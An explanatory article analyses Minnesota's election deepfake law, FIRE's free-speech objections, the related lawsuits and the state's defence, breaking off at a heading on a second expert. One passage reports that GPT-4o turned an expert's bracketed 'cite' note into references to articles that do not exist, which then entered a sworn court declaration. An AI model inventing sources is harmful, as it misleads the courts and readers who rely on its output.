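# FIRE's arguments against Minnesota's election deepfake law and the lawsuits over it

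## What the Minnesota law forbids and who opposes it

Minnesota Statutes section 609.771 makes it a crime to spread deepfakes in order to sway an election. A deepfake is a realistic synthetic or altered video, sound recording or image that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The legislature enacted the law in 2023 and amended it in 2024. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech organisation, is among those who argue that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A maker of political videos and a state legislator sued in federal court in 2024 to stop the state from enforcing the law, and the social media company X Corp. did the same in 2025. As of September 2026, no court had ruled on whether the law is constitutional.

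### The Harris video

Christopher Kohls posts conservative political commentary for a living on YouTube and X under the name "Mr Reagan". On July 26, 2024, he published a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then US vice president and a presidential candidate. He made it with an AI-generated voice, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, whose lawyers represent him. In the video, "Harris" calls herself "the ultimate diversity hire" and recalls Joe Biden teaching her to hide her incompetence. Kohls titled it "Kamala Harris Ad PARODY" on YouTube, where a notice also disclosed that it had been significantly edited or digitally generated.

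Elon Musk, who owns X, then shared the video there without the label or the notice. On July 27 Mary Franson, a member of the Minnesota House of Representatives, shared Musk's post on her own account, also without a label. Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota described these events in her *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). A preliminary injunction would have blocked enforcement of the law during the lawsuit. Provinzino noted that Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and the leader of the advocacy group Public Citizen had all treated Musk's version as realistic. When the case reached the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, Chief Judge Colloton cited evidence in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026) that users had reposted the video more than 240,000 times.

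Kohls posted the footage with a parody label, while Musk and Franson shared it without one. The law depends on what a reasonable viewer would believe, so the missing label could make sharing the footage a crime. Kohls and Franson sued in September 2024, naming Attorney General Keith Ellison and the county attorney of Douglas County, where Franson lives. Neither plaintiff had faced a penalty or the threat of one. Franson is an awkward plaintiff in one respect, since she voted for the law in 2023, although she opposed the 2024 amendments.

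### The elements of the crime

A prosecutor must prove six things: a deepfake, its dissemination, lack of consent, an election-related purpose, timing within the period the law covers, and a guilty state of mind. The first four have not changed since 2023.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, the text now in force, requires two things of a deepfake. The item must be "so realistic" that a reasonable viewer or listener would take it for a record of something the individual said or did, when the individual never said or did it. Its production must also have depended substantially on technical means rather than on someone's ability to impersonate the person physically or vocally. The law therefore does not cover a human impressionist, at least where the impression depends mostly on the performer's talent. It also does not cover an obvious fake, such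 as the picture Franson shared in September 2024 of Governor Tim Walz waving so hard that his forearms fly off. The definition never mentions AI, and a photograph altered by hand in an editing program could qualify. The person shown does not have to be a candidate. A fake of an election official, or of a celebrity who appears to endorse somebody, would count if it met the other requirements. Parody has no exemption, so whether the law covers it depends on the realism test, which the courts have so far read as letting labelled parody out.

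The crime is to disseminate a deepfake, or to enter into a contract or other agreement to disseminate one; making one is not an offence in itself. A person who passes on someone else's deepfake is therefore as exposed as the person who made it. The election provision does not define "disseminate", so the word's meaning is less clear than it should be. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 58--H.F.No. 1370*, the 2023 act that created section 609.771, also created a separate crime of spreading sexual deepfakes. For that crime, legislators defined dissemination as giving the item to even one person other than the individual shown. They also included exemptions for matters of public interest, research and education, and protected online platforms from liability for what their users post. The election provision has neither the exemptions nor the platform protection. A public leaflet, the Office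 of the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Minnesota Law Regulating Election-Related Deep Fakes 2024* (2024), describes the offence as "widely" sharing a deepfake, but that word is not in the statute. If a court borrowed the definition from the sexual deepfake crime, sending a deepfake to one friend would count as dissemination.

The law applies only if the depicted person did not consent to the dissemination and the sharer intended either to "injure a candidate" or to "influence the result of an election". Nearly all campaign speech is meant to influence an election. The legislature did not define "injure". A prosecutor need not prove that the sharer intended to deceive anyone, that any viewer believed the fake, or that the candidate lost a vote because of it.

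### What the legislature changed in 2024

For anyone who shares political videos, the most important change is that merely careless sharing is no longer a crime. Under the original text, the Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (2023), it was enough that the sharer "reasonably should know" that the item was a deepfake. Under that negligence standard, a court could convict someone who honestly believed a video was real but should have been more careful. The 2024 session law replaces those words with "acts with reckless disregard about whether" the item is a deepfake, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk that it is fake.

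The Eighth Circuit overlooked the change to the mental state requirement. Colloton wrote in February 2026 that the amendments "altered only the timing and penalty provisions", though the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had listed the new mental state among the changes a year earlier. The mistake probably didn't affect the outcome, because the appeals court was considering whether the amendments had given Franson a new reason to fear prosecution, and a change that narrows the crime could hardly have done that. But it matters to anyone judging the law on its merits, because the version the court quoted at the start of its opinion is harsher on mental state than the one now in force.

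In 2023 the crime covered dissemination within 90 days before an election. The 2024 session law replaced that window with two others. Both courts also mistakenly described the new windows as additions to the old one. The first new window covers the 90 days before a political party's nominating convention. The second opens when absentee voting starts before a presidential primary, or before a state or local primary, general or special election. Absentee voting in Minnesota normally begins 46 days before an election, so the period before a general election is now about half as long, while the run-up to a party convention is newly covered. The statute gives no closing date for the second window, although the natural reading is that it ends with the election. The Secretary of State's leaflet gave only the 2023 rules, including the 90-day period and the "should have known" standard.

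Legislators also added an exception for broadcasters and cable systems that federal law requires to air a candidate's deepfake. They left the definition of a deepfake unchanged, although the bill that went before a House committee in February 2024 would have rewritten it. The definition in that version depended on whether an altered recording gave a reasonable person a "fundamentally and materially different understanding" than the original would, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Lawmaker says 'aggressive' action needed to combat use of AI, deepfakes* (2024).

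### Penalties and injunctions

For most first offences, the maximum penalty is 90 days in jail, a $1,000 fine, or both. If the offender intended to cause violence or bodily harm, the maximum rises to 364 days and $3,000. However widely the video spreads, the highest maximum of five years and $10,000 applies only to people who commit the crime within five years of an earlier conviction under the same section.

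Since July 2024, courts must declare that a candidate for state or local office who is convicted under the law has forfeited the nomination or the office, which then becomes vacant. A related provision extends forfeiture to a candidate if someone else shared the deepfake with the candidate's "knowledge, consent, or connivance". A conviction also bars the offender from appointment to that office and certain others, though the session law limits the bar to the term of the office at stake in that election. These enhanced penalties were the contentious part of the 2024 bill. Representative Paul Torkelson tried and failed to delete them at the February hearing, objecting that "taking people off a ballot" went beyond what members had contemplated in 2023. The sponsor, Representative Zack Stephenson, answered that a candidate who knowingly breaks the law to win office deserves harsh treatment. Franson's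 lawsuit challenges the forfeiture provision separately, and her lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute believe that no other state has one like it.

Besides prosecution, the law lets four kinds of people ask a court for an injunction: the attorney general, a county or city attorney, the person depicted, and a candidate whom the deepfake has injured or is likely to injure. They may seek one against anyone who is violating the law or who they reasonably believe is "about to violate" it, so a rival campaign can go to court before a video appears. The Free Speech Center's *Political Deepfakes and Elections* treats this as a prior restraint, a government order that stops speech in advance, and notes that it goes further than California's comparable statutes.

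### The constitutional tests

Opponents mainly argue that section 609.771 is a content-based restriction, a law that applies to speech because of what the speech says. Most such laws must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass this test, so much of the argument in cases like these is about whether it applies.

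The Constitution can protect even a fabricated video. The leading case is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), about Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board who falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made such lies a crime, and a majority of the justices refused to treat false statements as a category outside the First Amendment. The government can still punish lies that do a recognised kind of harm, as in fraud, defamation or perjury. But the majority split over the test, with four justices applying the most exacting scrutiny and two, Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan, applying a more lenient standard. A state defending a deepfake law can make use of that split. It can also argue that a forged video of a candidate does a kind of concrete harm that a false claim about a medal does not.

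*Alvarez* is also a standard authority for counterspeech, the idea that false statements should be answered with true ones. The law review article *Election Integrity and the First Amendment* gives an example from California, where news publishers opposed the state's own deepfake bill. They pointed out that The Washington Post and others had debunked an altered video that made Nancy Pelosi look drunk.

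A law is overbroad if it covers a substantial amount of protected speech along with what it may validly punish. A court can then strike down the whole law, even if some applications would be lawful. The Supreme Court has called this remedy "strong medicine", and judges are reluctant to use it. A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, partly because police and prosecutors would then decide for themselves. An obvious vagueness objection to the Minnesota law is that it does not define "injure".

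Before a federal court considers any of this, the plaintiff needs standing, meaning a real injury, or a credible threat of one, that the court can remedy. People who sue before being prosecuted must show that they intend to engage in speech the law at least arguably forbids and that they face a credible threat of prosecution. This is difficult for satirists because the more obvious a parody is, the stronger its claim to protection but the weaker the argument that a law against realistic fakes covers it.

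### FIRE and the other opponents

X Corp. sued in April 2025, arguing that the law replaces platforms' judgment about content with the state's and threatens them with criminal liability when they get it wrong, according to Reuters' *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute and the Upper Midwest Law Center support Kohls and Franson. A third legal group, the Liberty Justice Center (2026), filed a friend-of-the-court brief in March 2026 urging the full Eighth Circuit to rehear their case.

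FIRE is a nonpartisan nonprofit that has defended free speech since 1999 through lawsuits, public advocacy and briefs in other people's cases. It is not a party to either Minnesota lawsuit and is not known to have filed a brief in either one. Its online explainer *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies*, last updated in October 2024, criticises the Minnesota law mainly for reaching well beyond defamation and for lacking an exception for satire. FIRE has also filed a brief in an appeal over a similar California law, which requires large platforms to remove deceptive election content. *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), written with TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, supports the challengers. The appeal has the same district court case number as the suit that Kohls filed against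 California in September 2024, ten days before he and Franson sued Minnesota.

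## FIRE's case against the law

FIRE criticises section 609.771 by name in two paragraphs of its 2024 explainer. It complains that "injure" is unclear and that influencing votes is the whole point of political speech. It also objects that a prosecutor need not prove deception or harm, that reckless disregard is enough for a conviction, that the law does not exempt parody, and that someone who merely shares a deepfake can go to jail. The rest of FIRE's argument is about election deepfake laws in general, and FIRE repeated it against bills in other states in 2025 and 2026.

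### The general argument

FIRE starts from the premise that the First Amendment protects speech made with AI, as it protects speech made with a printing press or a megaphone. *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech* (Coleman, 2026), FIRE's written testimony to Kentucky legislators, describes AI as one more tool that people use to communicate. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it does little for FIRE's case against the Minnesota law. If the tool makes no difference, a forged video has the same protection as a forged letter, which still leaves open how much protection a forgery has. The premise matters more against laws that single out AI, which Minnesota's does not.

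FIRE's next premise is that the First Amendment has no general exception for misinformation, because a government could use one to suppress its critics. FIRE accepts narrow exceptions, and its *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* lists fraud, defamation and appropriation (using someone's name or likeness commercially without permission). *Alvarez* supports FIRE here, but a state can still argue that a deepfake closely resembles something it may already punish, such as impersonating an official. The Electronic Privacy Information Center made this argument in defence of AB 2839, a California law against deceptive election media, but conceded that the law went further than the older laws.

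FIRE argues that these laws restrict speech because of its content, so they face strict scrutiny. It stresses that a state must first prove a real problem exists, and it thinks existing deepfake laws are "highly unlikely" to pass that test. The argument for strict scrutiny is well supported in Minnesota because the Eighth Circuit has twice held that it applies to restrictions on false political speech.

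### Rulings on comparable laws

In *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law that made it a crime to lie deliberately to promote or defeat a ballot question. The state had relied on common sense to show that false advertisements can change votes, and the court refused to restrict political speech on "mere conjecture". It also worried that private complainants could use the law to damage their opponents during a campaign. FIRE and TechFreedom rely on the case throughout their California brief, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) cited it when asking for an injunction for Kohls and Franson. The decision binds federal trial judges in Minnesota, but it concerned claims about ballot questions, which opponents can dispute on the merits, and did not involve a forgery of a candidate's voice.

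The second Eighth Circuit ruling came in August 2026. The Minnesota Voters Alliance, an election integrity group, wanted to keep telling people that felons on supervised release cannot vote. A state statute allows them to, but the group thinks the Minnesota Constitution forbids it. Section 211B.075 makes it a crime to spread information within 60 days of an election if the speaker knows it is materially false and intends to keep someone from voting. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Stras (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel that the group was entitled to a preliminary injunction.

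Much of Stras's reasoning also applies to deepfakes. He held that any regulation of false political speech must pass strict scrutiny, whichever *Alvarez* opinion controls. He rejected the comparison with fraud because section 211B.075 did not require a listener to act on the falsehood, and neither does section 609.771. The two laws are most alike in their injunction clauses. Section 211B.075 let officials and injured people go to court if they had "a reasonable basis to believe" that someone intended to break the law, and the deepfake law has almost the same test. Stras called the clause in section 211B.075 a prior restraint "of the worst kind" because the standard was low, safeguards were missing, and an order made just before an election would in practice be final. All three objections apply to the deepfake clause, so it is probably the most vulnerable part of the law.

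The outcome for the criminal provision is harder to predict. The Alliance was arguing about what the state constitution means, where fact and opinion are hard to separate, whereas a video forged to pass as real is not an opinion. Stras also pointed out that the state has contact details for every felon on supervision and could tell them their rights. It has no such list of the people who saw a deepfake. His ruling was preliminary, concerned the Alliance's own speech, and left the overbreadth claim undecided.

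FIRE more often cites the ruling on AB 2839 in Kohls's California case. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections. He mentioned the robocalls that used a fake Joe Biden voice to urge people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. But he held that California had not used the least restrictive means, because it could have relied on defamation and privacy law, or confined the statute to lies about when and where to vote or to falsehoods that actually cause voter interference or intimidation.

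AB 2839 differed from Minnesota's law in ways that help each side. It let anyone who received a deceptive video sue over it, which Mendez thought was the most significant way it went beyond defamation and fraud law. Minnesota lets far fewer people sue. Mendez also found that AB 2839 discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished only fakes likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. Minnesota's alternative test, intent to influence the result, also covers flattering fakes. But Minnesota's law carries a jail term and AB 2839 did not, which helps FIRE.

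FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) describes the California statute, AB 2839, as struck down. The court's reasoning supports that description, but the injunction protects only the named plaintiffs, and the decision does not bind courts in Minnesota. California appealed in the same litigation on September 19, 2025, but the issues in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) all concern AB 2655, the separate law on platforms. The brief cites the AB 2839 ruling as an authority, not as a decision under review, which suggests that California did not appeal that ruling.

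A Hawaii case is closer to Minnesota's because Hawaii had also made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media. The Hawaii law covered media that risked harming a candidate's reputation or prospects, or changing how people vote. Judge Shanlyn Park permanently blocked it in January 2026. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the decision as a victory for satire.

### FIRE's objections to the Minnesota wording

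FIRE asks what it means to "injure" a politician. The word could refer to a candidate's reputation, their chances of winning, or both. The Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State told the public that it meant harming a candidate's reputation. That reading is sensible, but the legislature did not write it into the statute. Mendez found similar language in a California law too vague. He noted that a deepfake of a candidate calling for open borders might appeal to some voters and repel others.

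The objection is weaker in Minnesota because the test there is whether the speaker meant to do harm, which a speaker ought to know. Under California's test, a speaker had to guess whether a video was likely to do harm. Stras also rejected a vagueness challenge to undefined words including "harm", "damage" and "loss", because people of ordinary intelligence can understand such terms. The same reasoning seems to apply to "injure".

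FIRE is right that political speech is meant to influence elections, so requiring that intent excludes very little of it. But the requirement doesn't make the law absurd. Sellers ordinarily want their customers' money, and the state can still punish those who get it by fraud. The law's other elements have to identify something blameworthy, and FIRE has a better argument that they don't. A person could break the Minnesota law without meaning to deceive anyone, actually deceiving anyone, or doing any harm.

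The realism requirement partly answers this objection. The law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, so any deepfake it covers could deceive somebody. But it may not have deceived anyone, and the sharer may not have meant it to. Someone might, for example, send a convincing fake to friends who all know it is a joke. Requiring an intent to deceive would exclude that case, but the law might still be unconstitutional. Mendez read *Alvarez* to mean that the First Amendment protects even some knowing lies, and that an intent to deceive voters is not enough by itself to remove that protection.

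FIRE's preferred comparison is with defamation. A candidate who sues for defamation must prove that a damaging statement was false, and that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. FIRE's complaint about reckless disregard is therefore its weakest. The Supreme Court chose that standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect critics of public officials, and accepted it for criminal libel later that year in *Garrison v. Louisiana*. FIRE also warns that in some states a person who reposts a deepfake could be guilty even if they believed it was authentic. That was a fair criticism of Minnesota's 2023 text, but an honest belief is now a defence there.

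The two laws differ more on falsity and harm. A deepfake can convey something true. FIRE and TechFreedom cite a 2026 attack advertisement by Senate Republicans in which a fake James Talarico, a Texas Democrat, speaks words that the real Talarico had written. They use the example against the California law, but Minnesota's definition also depends on whether the person actually did the speaking. On harm, Aaron Terr, FIRE's director of public advocacy, said on FIRE's podcast in October 2024 that defamation plaintiffs must prove actual damage to their reputation. This slightly overstates the requirement, since courts presume damage from some kinds of statement, but the statement must still be one that would lower a person's standing. A supporter who fakes a video of a candidate rescuing flood victims has not defamed the candidate, but could be guilty under Minnesota's law if the candidate never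 agreed to it.

FIRE concedes that the realism test should protect an obvious parody, but doubts that officials will apply it that way, given how Newsom and Klobuchar reacted to the Harris video. California's conduct gives this doubt some support. The state first told Mendez that a voter could have taken the video for real, but when he later asked whether AB 2839 covered it, the state's lawyer would not take a position.

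The possibility of jail makes each of these uncertainties more likely to deter speech. Most people gain very little from reposting a video, so even a small risk of prosecution is a good reason not to, though they may have had every right to post it. Stras put criminal sanctions among the least tailored ways of pursuing a government interest, because they deter the most lawful speech. However, prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and they have less reason than a rival campaign to bring a case out of spite. That safeguard does not apply to injunctions, which a candidate can seek directly.

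### Four test cases

Suppose that each of the following videos appears during the period the law covers, and that the person shown has not consented.

Kohls's original post is an example of a labelled parody. He knew the voice was fake and presumably hoped to influence voters, so the purpose and state of mind elements are easy to satisfy. The post doesn't meet the realism element, because a reasonable viewer who sees the word "parody" will not think Harris said those things. The courts have so far agreed.

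If the same clip had no label, only the realism element would change, and it is uncertain whether the clip would meet it. FIRE thinks the script gives the joke away, since no candidate would call herself "the ultimate diversity hire" in her own advertisement. A jury might agree, or it might decide that people scrolling past with half their attention could be fooled. Being certain that everyone will get the joke is no defence, because the test is whether the sharer knew the video was fake or recklessly disregarded that risk. This is FIRE's strongest example, because the speech is plainly political satire and the person sharing it cannot tell in advance whether sharing it is a crime.

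In *FIRE statement on California's 'deceptive media' law*, Terr warned that sharing a fake to expose it could violate AB 2839. A journalist who did this in Minnesota would know the item was fake, and that state's law has no exemption for news. But a prosecutor would also have to prove an intent to injure a candidate or influence the result, and a reporter who wants readers to know the truth has a good defense on that point. A campaign worker who debunks a rival's fake has a weaker defense, because the worker does want to affect the election. The worker would have to argue that the word "FAKE" across the picture makes it unrealistic, just as a parody label does. That argument should succeed, though it is weaker if the correction appears only in a caption above an unmarked clip.

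**A fake withdrawal on election eve.** The night before the vote, someone posts a convincing video in which a candidate announces that she is dropping out. If the sharer knows it is fake and wants her to lose, every element is present, and it is hard to see any value in the speech. FIRE's preferred laws do badly here:

- **Defamation** may not apply at all, because saying that someone has left a race is not obviously damaging to her reputation. If it did apply, the case would take months or years.
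- **False light**, a privacy claim that FIRE also mentions, is unavailable, since the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to recognise it in 1998.
- **Fraud**, as FIRE defines it, involves getting money or something else of material value, and a vote is neither.
- **Section 211B.075** might apply if the aim was to make her supporters stay at home. It offers a quick injunction, but that is the very remedy Stras condemned.
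- **Federal law** punishes conspiracies to stop people from voting. Prosecutors used it against Douglass Mackey, who in 2016 posted memes telling Hillary Clinton's supporters to vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023, and an appeals court threw out the conviction in 2025.
- **Federal robocall rules** would help only if the fake went out by telephone. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man behind the fake Biden calls about eight months after he sent them.

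None of these would do much before the polls closed, and section 609.771 might not either. A judge could order a known person to take the video down overnight, but by then strangers would have copied it, and the original poster might be anonymous or abroad. The law mainly adds deterrence. The fastest response would be a video from the candidate saying that she is still running, though it would help only if enough voters saw it in time.

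The authorities FIRE cites treat the eve of an election as a special case. FIRE and TechFreedom quote Justice Louis Brandeis's defence of counterspeech, which begins "If there be time". They also cite a ruling that distinguishes leaflets handed out on the eve of an election, when a candidate has little time to reply, from leaflets handed out months earlier. They use these passages to argue that California's 120-day window was far too long. By the same logic, Minnesota's window of about 46 days before a general election is also too long. A ban covering only the last few days would be much harder to attack, so the election eve case supports a narrower law than Minnesota's.

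### Alternatives and compulsory labels

FIRE wants states to enforce existing laws before writing new ones. It accepts that legislatures may fill gaps in those laws, as long as any new law is narrow and aimed at conduct the state can punish. A false announcement on election eve that a candidate has withdrawn looks like such a gap, though FIRE has not said so.

Its other remedies do not involve punishment. Candidates and journalists can answer a fake, and the public can learn to be more sceptical, as people did with retouched photographs. Mendez thought California could pay for campaigns to teach this scepticism. The 2024 explainer also says detection technology may help. This is hard to reconcile with FIRE's statement on the 2025 bills, in which FIRE argues that candidates could abuse such laws because no reliable technology exists to detect AI-made media.

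Many states require labels on political deepfakes instead of banning them, or combine the two approaches. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counted 31 states with political deepfake laws in mid-2026, some of which allow deepfakes that carry a disclaimer. FIRE opposes compulsory labels too, because they force people to say things they don't want to say. It also argues that labels will mislead viewers. Viewers will wrongly suspect deception when honest speakers label harmless uses of AI, such as generated footage of a cornfield, and once they expect labels, they will trust dishonest speakers' unlabelled fakes more. Terr compares labelling satire to making a comedian announce every joke.

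Minnesota's law does not require labels, but it gives satirists a strong reason to use them, because a label is the surest way to make a deepfake fail the realism test and so stay legal.

FIRE concedes that disclosure rules may be less onerous than outright bans. A label leaves the video up and lets voters judge it. The main obstacle to requiring one is the AB 2839 ruling, in which Mendez applied strict scrutiny to California's disclaimer and said that it "would kill the joke". But that disclaimer could fill the whole screen, and he also objected that California singled out parody and certain speakers when it could have required labels on deceptive content generally. A small label on every realistic fake of a candidate would avoid both problems, though a state would probably have to put the duty on the people who post such videos and not on platforms. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at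 the University of Minnesota, explained in MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025) that states can regulate those people but only the federal government can regulate platforms. The reason is Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. The label would still be compelled speech, and whoever forged the withdrawal video would ignore it.

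## Minnesota's defence and the expert declaration with invented sources

Attorney General Ellison answered the request for an injunction on November 1, 2024. He disputed Kohls's and Franson's right to sue and also defended the law on its merits. That defence relied heavily on his factual claim to the court that "counterspeech is insufficient to combat the unique harms that deepfakes inflict", which his opponents quoted in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (2024). To support the claim, he filed sworn declarations from two professors who study misinformation. One of them, Jeff Hancock of Stanford University, had used ChatGPT to help write his declaration, which cited two articles that do not exist.

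### The state's case for the law

Minnesota can easily show that it has an interest worth protecting, because courts have long treated honest elections as a compelling interest. Judge Mendez did so in *Kohls v. Bonta* even as he ruled against California. The Supreme Court has sometimes upheld restrictions on political speech under strict scrutiny to protect voters, as it did in *Burson v. Freeman* (1992) with Tennessee's ban on campaigning within 100 feet of a polling place. Minnesota cited *Burson* when it defended section 211B.075, its law against deceiving people about voting. *Burson* is less useful for defending the deepfake law, because Tennessee's campaigners could move down the street, whereas that law applies wherever someone posts the video.

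The state also argues that the law covers very little. States United's *Kohls v. Ellison — Artificial Intelligence & Election Misinformation (MN)*, a case summary by a nonprofit that represents Ellison without charge on appeal, stresses that the law concerns realistic depictions of real people without their consent. Provinzino gave this argument some support. She noted that the statute's realism test excludes parody as the Supreme Court has described it, which is speech that nobody could reasonably take as stating actual facts about a person. Ellison's lawyers went further, arguing that even the unlabelled copy of the Harris video fell outside the law because its content was too implausible for a reasonable person to believe. If that were right, FIRE would lose its best example of satire threatened by the law.

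The intent requirement also narrows the law somewhat by excluding deepfakes shared purely for entertainment. The time limit narrows it less than it appears to. In a year with a party convention in late May, a state primary in August and a general election in November, the law would apply for 90 days before the convention and about 46 days before each election. That is roughly half the year, even if each absentee voting window closes on election day.

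Ellison's most important argument is that "once a deepfake is unleashed on the world", counterspeech is unlikely to reach everyone whose decision the fake has affected, and cannot help people who never see it. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2024) answers that this is true of every falsehood. The government would have won *Alvarez* if counterspeech had to reach every listener.

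The plaintiffs are right about that, but the state has a better version of the argument. Anyone could have checked whether Xavier Alvarez held the Medal of Honor. A recording is different because people treat it as evidence in itself, and they would expect a candidate to deny it even if it were real. Proving that the recording is fake may take an expert and several days, so this argument is strongest just before a vote.

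The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had before it three examples of fakes released close to a vote. The first was the New Hampshire robocall in Joe Biden's voice. In Taiwan, a group linked to the Chinese Communist Party released a fake video on election day that showed a politician endorsing another candidate. In Slovakia, an audio recording in which a candidate appeared to say that he had rigged the vote spread a few days before the election. An earlier fake had made the same candidate appear to say that he planned to raise the price of beer. The court dated the Slovak election to early 2024, but it took place in September 2023.

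These examples show that people make such fakes and release them when there is little time to reply. They are much weaker evidence that the fakes work. Biden easily won the New Hampshire primary as a write-in candidate. The Taiwanese example appears to be a fake of Terry Gou, a businessman who had already left the race, and Microsoft reported that YouTube removed it before it reached many people. Slovakia is the state's best example, because the candidate's party had been near the top of the polls and came second, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the defeat. The fake was also harder to rebut because Slovakia, unlike Minnesota, requires the media and politicians to stop campaigning for the last 48 hours before a vote.

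### Why the state needed experts

Strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state, and Minnesota has failed to meet it before. In *281 Care Committee* the Eighth Circuit required the state to "dispel the generally accepted proposition that counterspeech may be a logical solution". In 2006 a federal judge blocked a Minnesota restriction on video games. The attorney general at the time had relied on an article, but the judge found that it described flaws in its own evidence that were too serious for it to support the state's case.

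Ellison therefore needed someone to testify about how deepfakes affect voters. According to Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations*, the state asked Hancock to explain how AI influences misinformation on social media, probably to help establish a compelling interest. Both of Ellison's experts also concluded that counterspeech was not enough. That was the more valuable part of their evidence, because a compelling interest is fairly easy to establish and the dispute is mostly about alternatives such as counterspeech.

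### How the false citations got into the declaration

Hancock directs the Stanford Social Media Lab, has studied deception for years and gave a popular 2012 TED talk called "The future of lying". In February 2023 he told Stanford's news service that language models could "make stuff up". The state paid him $600 an hour. In his declaration, signed under penalty of perjury, he said that deepfakes amplify misinformation and undermine trust in democratic institutions.

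The plaintiffs' lawyers tried to look up one of Hancock's sources, a 2023 article called "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior", supposedly by Hwang, Zhang and Wang. The journal was real, but the cited pages contained unrelated articles, and the permanent link led to an error message. On November 15 the lawyers asked the court to exclude the declaration. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, then checked the other references. He reported in Reason (*Apparent AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Court Filing Supporting Anti-AI-Misinformation Law*) that he could not find another cited article, "Deepfakes and the Illusion of Authenticity".

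Hancock explained the errors in a second declaration on November 27. He had surveyed the research with Google Scholar and GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. He had also written bullet points and asked GPT-4o to turn them into a short paragraph. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT ‘hallucinations’ in court statement* (2024) reports that the bullet points contained the word "cite" in brackets, to remind him to add references later. GPT-4o replaced it with an invented reference. "GPT-4o must have interpreted my note to myself as a command," Hancock wrote, as quoted in Minnesota Reformer's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI* (2024). He pasted the text into his declaration without noticing. A third error was a wrong list of authors for an article that does exist.

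This explains how the references got into the declaration, but it doesn't fully explain why Hancock failed to notice them. He said he had edited the draft "extensively", which the plaintiffs found hard to believe of an expert who had overlooked two invented articles in his own field. They also wanted to know what else GPT-4o had contributed. Hancock could not remember exactly what he had typed, but ChatGPT keeps a history of conversations, so the plaintiffs asked Ellison's office to have him preserve it. The office replied that it had passed the request to Hancock's lawyer.

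Ellison's office said it had not known about the false citations, and asked permission to file a corrected version citing real articles. Hancock stood "firmly behind" the substance and said the corrections changed none of his conclusions. The plaintiffs objected that the correction came almost four weeks after the filing deadline and 12 days after they had raised the problem.

They also objected to one of the replacements. Hancock had claimed that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than written misinformation, because video engages several senses at once. He now cited his own editorial in support, but the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute pointed out that it says people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video. The editorial also suggests that deepfakes could do more harm, but that is a prediction, not a finding. This criticism is more damaging than the one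 about the missing articles, because it suggests that the invented reference had concealed a gap in the evidence that the real reference did not fill.

### The order of January 10, 2025

Provinzino heard the motions in December and excluded Hancock's testimony on January 10, 2025. She explained her decision in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*. The plaintiffs had wanted her to apply the full *Daubert* test, which federal judges use to decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a trial. She instead assessed each expert's "competence, personal knowledge and credibility", because a preliminary injunction proceeding is less formal than a trial.

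Hancock failed even this looser test. Provinzino found his explanation plausible, did not think he had cited fake sources on purpose, and allowed that his claims might be accurate. But he had sworn to a document containing false statements, and this "shatters his credibility with this Court". She was particularly troubled that he normally uses reference software to check citations in his academic articles but had not done so for a sworn declaration. She objected to his failure to check the AI's results, not to his using AI for research. Since she would not consider his testimony in any form, she denied as moot the request to file a corrected version.

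Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they file something with a court. Provinzino accepted that Ellison's office had not known about the fake citations, thanked it for its candour and imposed no sanction. But she reminded its lawyers that they had a "personal, nondelegable responsibility" to check their filings, which they could not leave to their expert. She suggested that a reasonable inquiry may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and what they did to verify its output. The law firm Dechert (2024) had already gone further in a note about the case, advising lawyers to be wary of letting experts use AI to draft any of their testimony.

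The order applies only to the request for a preliminary injunction, so it does not stop the state from offering new expert evidence if the case reaches the merits. It also did not hurt Ellison's opposition to the injunction, which Provinzino denied the same day because Franson had waited too long to ask for it. She remarked that the expert opinions were "largely irrelevant" to the question of delay.

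### The second expert

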